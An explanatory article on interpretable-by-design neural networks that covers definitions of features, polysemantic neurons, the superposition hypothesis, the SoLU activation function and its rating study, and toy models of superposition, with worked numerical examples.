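# Neural networks designed to be interpretable, and what they count as a feature

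## Features, neurons and units with several meanings

The people who train a neural network do not choose what it learns, and nobody can simply read this from its billions of numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the network into parts that a person can understand. Most of this work explains an ordinary network after training. A smaller body of work changes the architecture or the training so that each internal part should have one meaning from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups these methods under the heading "interpretability by design" and lists networks with sparse features, sparse weights or sparse attention among them.

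Both approaches look for features, which are components of a network's internal state that each make sense on their own. What counts as a feature is much less settled than the word's popularity suggests, and anyone who tries to build a network with one meaning per part has to adopt a definition, knowingly or not.

### A transformer layer

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding that the network looks up for the token, and each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models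 and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head copies information from the residual stream at one position into the residual stream at another. This is how a word late in a sentence can depend on an earlier word. After attention comes the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. For a residual vector x, leaving out normalisation and constant terms, it computes

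h = f(Ax), and then x′ = x + Bh.

The matrix A turns the residual vector into a longer list of numbers. The function f then acts on each number separately; a common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The matrix B turns the list back into a vector the same length as the residual vector. The entries of h are the layer's neurons, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. The weights (the entries of A and B) stay fixed after training, while the activations (the values of x and h) change with every input.

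### Why researchers split activations into parts

A network's weights define it completely, but we can rarely understand them without also understanding its activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (an informal note of June 2022), Olah explains why by comparing weights to the instructions of a program and activations to its variables. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Likewise, a weight connects two activations and makes sense only once both of them do. Transformers with attention and no MLP layers are an exception, because they are linear enough that one can rewrite them in terms of their inputs and outputs alone. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer prevents this rewriting.

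The activations need explaining, but a layer has far too many possible activation vectors to examine each one. If a layer has 100 neurons and each is only on or off, it has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30. If each neuron has its own meaning, however, 100 descriptions cover every state. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the general gain as the difference between understanding N features and understanding a space of activations whose volume grows like exp(N).

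The saving depends on each neuron keeping the same meaning whatever the other neurons are doing. If the meaning of neuron 7 changed with the state of neuron 12, a hundred descriptions would not be enough, and we would again have to describe combinations of neuron states. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) define a decomposable representation as one that divides into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They consider this the most important property a representation can have for their purposes.

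Olah argues that even the small part of the space that real inputs occupy has a great many dimensions, since almost any object could enter a given photograph from any side. He was once invested in the objection that people may only need to understand that part.

Granted that activations need splitting up, the coordinates of the vector look like the natural place to cut. For the residual stream they are a poor choice. Take any invertible matrix M. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by M, and let every matrix that reads from it apply M⁻¹ first. The stream now carries Mx where it used to carry x, and the next layer computes

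(AM⁻¹)(Mx) = Ax,

exactly as before. Say that x is (3, 1) and that a later layer reads it with the weights (2, 5), which gives 2·3 + 5·1 = 11. Let M send a pair (a, b) to (a + b, a − b). The stream now holds (4, 2), the reading weights become (3.5, −1.5), and the result is 14 − 3 = 11 again. Every coordinate has changed and the function has not. Whatever the number 3 in the first coordinate seemed to mean, it was an accident of the description.

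A nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately removes this freedom. ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If M is applied first, the vector becomes (2, 4), which ReLU leaves unchanged because both entries are positive, and undoing M then gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The architecture therefore singles out one set of axes, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. They use the word "neuron" only for the coordinates of such a basis. In a transformer, the MLP activations have a privileged basis, while token embeddings, attention vectors and the residual stream do not. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what an individual neuron means, but it does not guarantee a simple answer.

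The transformer architecture allows the axes of the residual stream to be arbitrary, but in trained models they are not entirely so. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a model with 200 million parameters. They replaced the usual normalisation step with one that treats all rotated axes alike, trained the model, and then applied a random rotation to every matrix that touched the stream. The loss barely changed, and varying the random starting point for training made a much larger difference. Yet in a typical layer of their ordinary model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. After ruling out normalisation and rounding error, they tentatively attributed these values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to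 each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. These results don't show what the coordinates mean, and a designer who wants single residual channels to carry meanings will still have to add something that encourages this.

### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

MLP neurons at least have the right kind of axes, and some respond very cleanly to a single feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron and found units that respond to curves of a particular orientation. They give seven arguments that these units are curve detectors. When they rotated an image, for instance, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation took over. When they set the weights by hand according to their theory of how the detectors work, the resulting detectors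 behaved much like the originals.

Another neuron in the same network, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether these share a visual property that people fail to notice, Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image step by step to excite a chosen neuron. It produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. They call such a neuron polysemantic, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one kind of input.

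The problem seems to be worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* collects similar earlier observations, including a 2020 finding by Geva and colleagues that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. It also cites Szegedy and colleagues (2013), who found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. That result is hard to reconcile with the curve detectors, and it is a reason not to treat the clearest examples as typical.

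Polysemantic neurons cause the most difficulty when someone tries to interpret the weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which no one can consider individually.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in *Softmax Linear Units*, however, that a neuron that is hard to interpret might represent one genuine feature that humans don't understand. For example, the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Researchers were puzzled by these neurons until they realised that such a contrast helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. But for a neuron that responds to a cat's paw and the front of a car, each recognisable by itself, the simpler explanation is that the network has combined unrelated features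 in one neuron.

Training might give a neuron several meanings by chance, since nothing forces each feature to line up with a single neuron. A case in *Zoom In* looks less accidental. A middle layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car neuron, which detects wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. An inability to tell cars from dogs cannot explain this mixture, because the network had already separated them. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still recover whether a car or a dog was present as long as the two seldom appear together.

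The superposition hypothesis generalises from that case. It holds that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction (a pattern across many neurons) and letting the directions overlap. If features 1, 2, … have strengths x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, …, the layer's activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … .

A small example shows why this can work. A layer with two neurons can represent three features, such as cat, car and dog, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by projecting the activation vector onto that feature's direction. If only "cat" is present, with strength 1, then reading "cat" gives 1, while reading "car" or "dog" gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, so all three readings are correct. If "cat" and "car" are both present with strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1,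 and a ReLU doesn't correct this. The harm from this error, called interference, depends on how often features occur together, so the scheme is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

Larger spaces can fit more features per dimension than the two-neuron case suggests. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, but the number that are almost at right angles, within some fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with n. A model plausibly has many features to store. In the toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues note that a language model might benefit from a feature for every person ever mentioned in writing, and there are presumably more such people than the model has neurons. They also give an exact criterion for superposition, which is that WᵀW has no inverse, where W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions.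 This is unavoidable once there are more features than dimensions. The criterion also applies to the residual stream, which has no neurons in the strict sense.

On this account, the nonlinear function in an MLP layer encourages features to line up with single neurons, while sparsity makes it useful for the layer to represent more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues produced both outcomes in small artificial networks. What happens in real networks is a separate question.

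Polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features, one in the direction (1, 1) and the other in the direction (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but a change of axes would separate the features because there are only two of them in two dimensions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda that makes this distinction. Under superposition, no change of axes can separate all the features, because there are more features than axes. A researcher can then either extract a longer list of directions from the finished network or build a network with less superposition. *Softmax Linear Units* took the second approach, introducing the SoLU activation function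 to encourage one meaning per neuron.

### What counted as a feature by 2022

The claim that a layer has more features than neurons depends on a definition of "feature", since features can't be counted without one. *Zoom In* defines a feature broadly in its glossary, as any scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that assigns a number to each image or text. It uses "meaningful feature" only for a feature that responds to a property people can articulate. By 2022 the same circle of researchers had become more doubtful, and *Toy Models of Superposition* offers three working definitions without committing to any of them.

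One definition is again that a feature is any function of the input. This is too broad. If "cat" and "car" are features, so are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, would then represent a valid feature, and the complaint about polysemantic neurons would no longer apply.

Another definition is that features are the human-understandable concepts present in the input. This excludes the arbitrary mixtures and fits the examples that first interested people in features. But it also makes what counts as a feature depend on what people currently understand. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program. If it relies on some chemical structure that chemists have not yet recognised, it would seem odd to call that structure a feature only after somebody publishes an explanation.

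Toy Models of Superposition was written with a definition in mind under which a property of the input counts as a feature if a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many vision models. (Olah and colleagues had reported them in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as InceptionV1, but called their evidence for universality anecdotal.) Humans need not understand the property. The definition presumably excludes "cat plus car", on the assumption that large networks would not dedicate neurons to such mixtures. The paper acknowledges that the definition is slightly circular. According to a footnote, even arbitrarily large models may keep a large fraction of their features in superposition, although any given feature should get its own neuron at some size, provided that features differ in importance. So no single network, however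 large, need have a neuron for every feature. According to the same footnote, the definition is not much help for features that researchers have seen only in superposition, which is the common case.

This last definition refers to a larger network, usually one that nobody has trained, rather than to the network under study. The larger network must have neurons, and therefore a privileged basis, but the definition does not specify its nonlinear function, training data or training objective. If different choices led large networks to dedicate neurons to different properties, there would be different lists of features. The definition of "feature" therefore relied on an idealised architecture before most attempts to build one.

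In his note, Olah preferred a fourth definition, in which features are whatever independent units a representation can be decomposed into. This definition does not need an imaginary network, but it assumes there is one correct decomposition, and Olah himself calls it a bit fuzzier.

Later papers have not settled what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that the word is used for single neurons, directions and the components of circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates two senses that all the definitions above tend to blur. "Feature" can mean a vehicle, such as a neuron or direction inside the model, or the content that the vehicle represents, such as *curve* or *the Golden Gate Bridge*. This distinction is useful for judging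 redesigned networks.

### Three claims about a redesigned network

If someone changed the architecture of InceptionV1, retrained it, and found a neuron that responds only to cars, the result could show at least three things.

The new design may expose a feature that the ordinary network also has. InceptionV1 would then already have represented cars, in a direction spread over its dog neurons, and the new network would represent the same content in a more convenient form. This is a claim about both networks, so studying only the new one cannot establish it. Researchers would have to find the matching direction in the ordinary network and show that interfering with it has a corresponding effect on the output. The claim also assumes that ordinary networks are made of features. Bricken and colleagues ask whether they are, or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.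 They don't take a side, although they think the recurrence of similar features in different models suggests that features exist beyond any one model.

The new design may instead produce a network with different features. If features can no longer share neurons, training might drop some rare ones, or the network might sort vehicles in a way the ordinary network never did. Worse accuracy would hint at this, but equal accuracy would not rule it out, since two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. The neuron that responds only to cars would then be a real finding about the new network, but poor evidence of how the ordinary one works.

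The remaining possibility is that the design changes which things people call features. Those who study the ordinary network may count directions, while those who built the new one may count neurons, entries in a learned list of vectors, or whole subnetworks, depending on the design. Two researchers could then agree about every weight and activation and still list different features for the same network. More measurement would not settle their dispute unless they first agreed on what a feature is for, whether that is predicting the effect of an intervention, describing the computation briefly, or giving a person something to read. A single design can give cars their own neuron, lose some rarer feature in the process, and also change what people count as a feature.

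## SoLU: an activation function meant to give each neuron one meaning, 2022

An MLP layer has neurons because of its nonlinear function, so that function is a natural thing to change if the neurons each end up with several meanings. Elhage and colleagues did this in *Softmax Linear Units*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2022. They noted that people who reverse-engineer a neural network can, unusually, also design the hardware, so to speak, on which the learned program runs. They wanted a network that would take less work to reverse-engineer and still perform well enough for people to use, though they didn't expect one that anyone could read at a glance.

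### From GeLU to SoLU

Transformers of the time often used an activation function called GeLU, the Gaussian error linear unit. Hendrycks (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed it as a function that weights each input by its size, where ReLU only checks whether the input is positive. A close approximation is

GeLU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x).

The sigmoid turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for large positive inputs, so they pass through almost unchanged, and close to 0 for large negative ones. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input.

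Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which extends the same idea to a whole list of numbers. It raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

The results are positive and add up to 1. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each entry of x by its own share:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x).

One neuron can now get a larger share only if the others get less. The table shows both functions applied to four layers of four neurons each. The paper gives the SoLU results for the first three inputs, rounded more coarsely.

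| Input | GeLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.94, 1.94, 1.94, 1.94) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |

In the second row, SoLU almost silences the neurons at 1 because others are at 4, while GeLU barely changes them. This is lateral inhibition, a neuroscience term for active cells suppressing their neighbours. The first and last rows show why it might encourage one meaning per neuron. Both input vectors have length 4, but SoLU reduces the one along a single neuron only to 3.79 and the one spread over four neurons to 1. If a feature's influence on later layers depends on the length of its vector, training may favour placing the feature on one neuron.

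However, SoLU shrinks a spread-out vector by the same amount whatever the vector represents. The input (2, 2, 2, 2) could be one feature spread over four neurons, which the design is meant to discourage, or four features that happen to occur together, each with its own neuron, which is the intended result. The entries of SoLU(x) add up to a weighted average of the entries of x, so their sum can never exceed the largest input, however many neurons are active.

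### The cost in performance and the LayerNorm that removed it

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, since a function that discourages superposition should leave the model with fewer features to use.

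They then found that they could remove the cost with one more step, a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard operation in transformers. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(v) = (v − mean(v)) / sd(v).

Layer normalization also applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate, but this doesn't affect the argument here. The MLP layer's function f became LN(SoLU(x)), and nearly all of the paper's results are for models that use this combination.

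Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at sizes from 1 layer to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, with each size roughly four times the one before. They converted differences in loss (the training error on predicting the next token) into equivalent differences in model size. At every size, a SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times as large, and at 50 billion parameters the ratio was 1.01. The losses ranged from 1.6 to 3 and mostly differed by no more than about 0.01. Across seven sets of test questions, the SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with no consistent trend overall. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

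Elhage and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison if anything favours the ordinary models. They put this much effort into performance because a company that spends millions of dollars training a model is unlikely to accept a worse one for the sake of interpretability. They remark that an interpretable architecture is easy to find if performance doesn't matter, since one could always replace the network with a linear regression.

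### How spread-out features get through

Elhage and colleagues originally added LayerNorm on a hunch that it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They came to believe that at least part of the improvement occurred because LayerNorm lets back in the superposition that SoLU was meant to reduce.

Consider a feature that four neurons share, with the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). The exponentials are about 2.72, 2.72, 0.37 and 0.37, which add up to 6.17, so the softmax shares are 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06. SoLU therefore gives

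(0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06).

The pattern has shrunk to about a third of its length. Next comes LayerNorm. The average of the four entries is 0.19, and subtracting it leaves (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The standard deviation is 0.25, and dividing by it gives (1, 1, −1, −1), exactly the pattern that went in. (The paper's own example of a spread-out vector, (1, 1, 1, 1), would not survive, because LayerNorm subtracts the average and so turns any vector with equal entries into zero.)

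LayerNorm discards a vector's overall size and keeps its shape, so it would have produced the same result if the pattern had been a tenth as strong. SoLU penalizes spread-out features by shrinking them, so LayerNorm can undo that penalty.

It can't do this when a single neuron is firing strongly at the same time. The next table shows what both steps do to three inputs: a feature on the first neuron alone, the spread-out feature alone, and the sum of the two.

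| Present | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread-out feature | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Both | (5, 1, −1, −1) | (4.89, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

When both features are present, the spread-out feature nearly vanishes, and the output is almost the same as for the single-neuron feature alone. This matches a hypothesis in the paper that SoLU sorts features into two tiers. Features that line up with a neuron dominate whenever they are present, while other features have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active and LayerNorm restores them to full size. The separation would be less clean in a real layer with thousands of neurons than in this layer of four, but the arithmetic is the same.

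### What the softmax denominator does

The same property of LayerNorm has a more surprising consequence. Let S stand for the sum exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ), so that each entry of SoLU(x) is xᵢ exp(xᵢ) / S. S is a single positive number that all the neurons in the layer share on a given token. If every entry of a vector is divided by S, then so are its mean and its standard deviation, and the factor cancels in LN. Therefore

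LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x) / S) = LN(x * exp(x)).

The softmax denominator has no effect on what the model computes. Someone could train a network with x * exp(x) followed by LayerNorm, switch to SoLU afterwards, and get identical outputs apart from rounding. Elhage and colleagues mention this as a way to avoid the small amount of computation the softmax requires.

But the denominator was how SoLU made neurons compete. Without it, each entry of x * exp(x) depends only on that neuron's input, as with GeLU. The function still grows very steeply. An input of 4 gives 218 and an input of 1 gives 2.7, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 80 to 1. Neurons also still compete somewhat through LayerNorm, because one very large entry raises the standard deviation by which all the entries are divided.

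The denominator does affect the activations that researchers examine, since Elhage and colleagues chose to interpret the activations after SoLU and before LayerNorm. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 3 on two different tokens. On the first token the other three neurons are at 0, and on the second token one of them is at 5. The neuron's value of x * exp(x) is 60 both times, but its SoLU activation is 2.6 on the first token and 0.35 on the second. A researcher who collects the texts on which this neuron fires most strongly would include the first token and might never see the second. Describing the model with or without the denominator leaves its weights and outputs the same, but affects which texts appear to define the neuron.

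The rest of the network receives the layer's output only after LayerNorm, when the matrix B multiplies the normalized values and writes the result back to the residual stream. In the table above, the first neuron's activation before LayerNorm is 3.79 for its own feature and 0.44 for the spread-out feature, so the second looks negligible at 12% of the first. After LayerNorm the values are 1.73 and 1, so the second is 58% of the first.

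### The rating study

To test whether SoLU's neurons were easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues had to assess many of them. They could not study each one carefully, since researchers had needed two papers to establish what a handful of curve detectors in a vision model do. Instead, they asked whether a neuron had a plausible interpretation at first glance.

For each neuron, a rater saw around 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red marked how strongly it fired on each token. After one to two minutes, the rater decided whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. If so, the neuron counted as interpretable. The raters had helped write the paper, but they did not know which model a neuron came from, and neurons from both kinds of model appeared in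 random order.

For each of five model sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), the study took 60 neurons from the SoLU version and 60 from the ordinary version. It took another 60 from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660.

In the models with up to 40 layers, raters marked about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%. The control model's share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model of its size.

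The first of these results is unlikely to be due to chance. With 60 neurons in each group, chance would typically shift the difference between the two percentages by about 9 points, and the gap was 25 points at four sizes in a row. The benefit shrank most in the 64-layer models, which were the closest to those that people wanted to understand, and the evidence for it there is much weaker. The difference was roughly 25 neurons against 20, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues describe the gain as smaller but still above zero, but 120 neurons are too few to establish that. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that something about training very deep models weakens the effect.

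The control also suggests that the softmax isn't responsible for all of the improvement, since LayerNorm alone produced around half of it. This isn't very surprising, because LayerNorm by itself makes neurons compete to some extent. But the control was one model with 60 neurons, and its result was only about 12 points from those on either side, so LayerNorm's true share could be much larger or smaller.

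One of the three raters marked only about 20% of ordinary neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. All three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. When they discussed the difference afterwards, they found that the stricter rater had been less willing to ignore small activations.

### What the neurons seemed to respond to

The ratings count neurons but don't describe what they represent. Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models informally. They report that they had been unable to find most of what they describe in these models in ordinary ones.

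The best-supported example comes from the model with one layer. A neuron in it fires on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits and often appears in web addresses. In a one-layer model a neuron can affect the output only directly, so by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that turns the final residual vector into a score for each possible next token, one can read off which tokens it makes more likely. The base64 neuron raises the scores of fragments of random mixed-case text and lowers those of common English words. This check doesn't depend on the selected passages, and it agrees with them: the neuron detects base64 and predicts more of it. (LayerNorm makes the calculation less exact than it sounds.)

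In the larger models, neurons in early layers often seemed to assemble tokens into words or distinguish between senses of a token. One neuron responds to "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none responds to the English verb. Some middle-layer neurons were more abstract, such as one that fires on numbers only when they count people. Neurons near the output often did the reverse of the early ones and broke words back into tokens. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers".

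The largest change was in the first MLP layer, where Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with ordinary models despite considerable effort. They call this work exploratory and are not very confident in most of their interpretations of single neurons. They also made no systematic comparison with ordinary models in this part of the work. Still, going from understanding almost nothing in a layer to having dozens of testable guesses about it is a gain, even if a fair number of the guesses are wrong.

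### The "left" and "right" neuron

The rating study relied on strong firings before LayerNorm, but the two-tier hypothesis predicts that the firings that don't fit a neuron's apparent meaning will be weak ones after LayerNorm. To check this, Elhage and colleagues collected passages on which neurons fired at many different levels, and compared the levels before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more passages didn't fit the interpretation after LayerNorm, especially where the neuron was only slightly active.

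One author then tried to quantify this for a single neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted around a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, passages unrelated to "left" or "right" were much more common after LayerNorm than before it.

This result covers only one neuron, and the author who sorted the passages knew which came from after LayerNorm. The paper acknowledges that the result may be biased but considers the effect too striking to be unreal. One would also expect the effect from LayerNorm's arithmetic. When no neuron in the layer fires strongly, LayerNorm enlarges whatever spread-out pattern is present, and the "left" and "right" neuron takes part in some of those patterns along with many other neurons.

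SoLU makes some features easy to find by giving them their own neurons. Other features, which probably matter a great deal for performance, may be harder to study than in an ordinary model because they appear only as small activations that researchers tend to ignore. Elhage and colleagues worried most that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly conclude that they had found all the features. They still considered SoLU an improvement because they understood many more features than before.

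They later became less confident in the rating study. In a note added to the paper after publication, they explain that the strongest examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped this would also be a reasonable sign of whether it has one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least for models designed so that strong activations have one meaning. SoLU is such a design because it favors features that stand out on a single neuron, and the raters saw only neurons' strongest activations. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore applies only to those activations, and the study did not measure the share of neurons that are monosemantic. They recommend looking at the full range of a neuron's activations instead, as Anthropic's researchers later did in their work on sparse autoencoders.

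### Whether the result supports superposition

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues presented their SoLU results as the first evidence about why neurons in real language models are polysemantic. They argue that superposition was probably useful to the models, because discouraging it made them perform worse and performance recovered once LayerNorm made superposition possible again. They call this evidence circumstantial.

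There is at least one serious alternative to the superposition account of why LayerNorm helps. SoLU alone also shrinks the layer's output when several features occur together, even if each has a neuron to itself. This could hurt a model that has no superposition at all, and LayerNorm would help by restoring the output to a normal size. The researchers originally added LayerNorm for a similar reason. The "left" and "right" neuron gives some independent support to the superposition account, because an improvement in scale alone wouldn't predict unrelated passages among the weak activations. But even those passages show only that features are spread over several neurons, not that there are more features than neurons.

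A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Interpretability isn't free*, went further and took the paper as a hint that the core of the interpretability problem is insoluble. Results from one activation function aren't enough to support that conclusion. The experiments show that one way of discouraging spread-out features hurt the model's performance, and that the version that hurt it less let some of those features back in. Barez and colleagues conclude more narrowly in their 2026 survey that a constraint on one part of a network may leave the incentive to compress features intact, so that the compression moves elsewhere. They use this to motivate constraints on the whole network, such as making most of its weights zero.

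### A feature as what a neuron does when it fires strongly

Elhage and colleagues define features broadly enough to include some that no single neuron represents, and they clearly believe such features exist. But in practice, their rating study counted only properties that a person could put into words within two minutes and that explained most of a single neuron's strongest activations, measured before LayerNorm.

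The narrower notion of a feature is useful for taking a quick inventory of a network, and a strong response to a recognisable property is often a good place to start an investigation. But it doesn't provide the shorter description of the network that made features attractive, because that requires each neuron to keep its meaning at every level of activation. If a neuron means "left or right" at full strength but takes part in a dozen unrelated patterns at half strength, its description has to include those patterns too. A researcher who leaves them out will mispredict the network when no neuron is strongly active.

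Later papers described the result more broadly. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) presents an algorithm that automatically works out which tokens and contexts activate a neuron. It tests the algorithm on a SoLU model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each, on the grounds that such models have more neurons that represent a single feature. Barez and colleagues also credit SoLU with more monosemantic neurons, but add that the weaker neurons remain polysemantic and that LayerNorm can amplify them. Neither description is unreasonable as shorthand, but the evidence for both is the rating study, which shows only that more neurons look monosemantic when they activate most strongly.

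### Whether the ordinary model has the same features

The rating study also doesn't show whether a SoLU model represents the same things as an ordinary model in a more readable form. Elhage and colleagues lean towards thinking so, calling it striking that two networks can perform equivalent computations while one has a much more readable internal state. But their evidence for equivalence is that the two kinds of model perform about equally well, which could be true even if their internals were quite different.

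In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the models' internals more directly, using a method called stitching. They ran text through the early layers of one trained model, passed the residual stream through a linear map, and fed the result into the later layers of another. They trained only the linear map. If the two models represent the same information and differ only by a change of axes, the map can translate between them, and the combined model should predict text about as well as the originals. They used small models with three and four layers (9.4 and 13 million parameters), some with GeLU and some with SoLU.

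Brown and colleagues found that stitching early SoLU layers to late GeLU layers raised the loss the most, in both model sizes and at every layer they tried. Stitching early GeLU layers to late SoLU layers did better, but not as well as stitching a GeLU model to itself. Stitching a SoLU model to itself worked best. The researchers suggest that GeLU models' representations may contain strictly more useful information, and conjecture that SoLU effectively reduces a layer's capacity.

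The ordering could equally mean that SoLU's later layers are just easier to attach things to. When Brown and colleagues joined a model to itself, SoLU did better than GeLU, and when they mixed the two kinds, the combination that ended in SoLU layers did better than the one that ended in GeLU layers. The paper notes that SoLU models seem easier to stitch with. If that explains the asymmetry, GeLU models need not contain anything extra. Even so, each kind of late layer worked better with early layers of its own kind, which suggests that the two activation functions lead to representations that a linear map can't fully translate into each other. The experiment doesn't identify any specific feature that one model has and the other lacks, and Brown and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for much larger models. But to the extent that the representations differ, a neuron for "die"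 in Afrikaans is a finding about the SoLU model and would have to be looked for separately in a GeLU model.

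## From redesigning models to decomposing them, 2022 to 2023

The SoLU results were hard to interpret partly because nobody has a list of the features a language model contains. Three months later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves and training very small networks to store them. They still considered redesigning the model one way to deal with superposition. About a year later, many of the same researchers had abandoned that approach and were training a second network to decompose an ordinary model's activations.

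### A network whose features are known in advance

An input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, and each number is by definition the strength of one feature. It is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

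As before, the columns of W are the feature directions. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and b adds a constant to each output. Training minimises the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. In a real model, a feature's importance would be how much it improves the predictions.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

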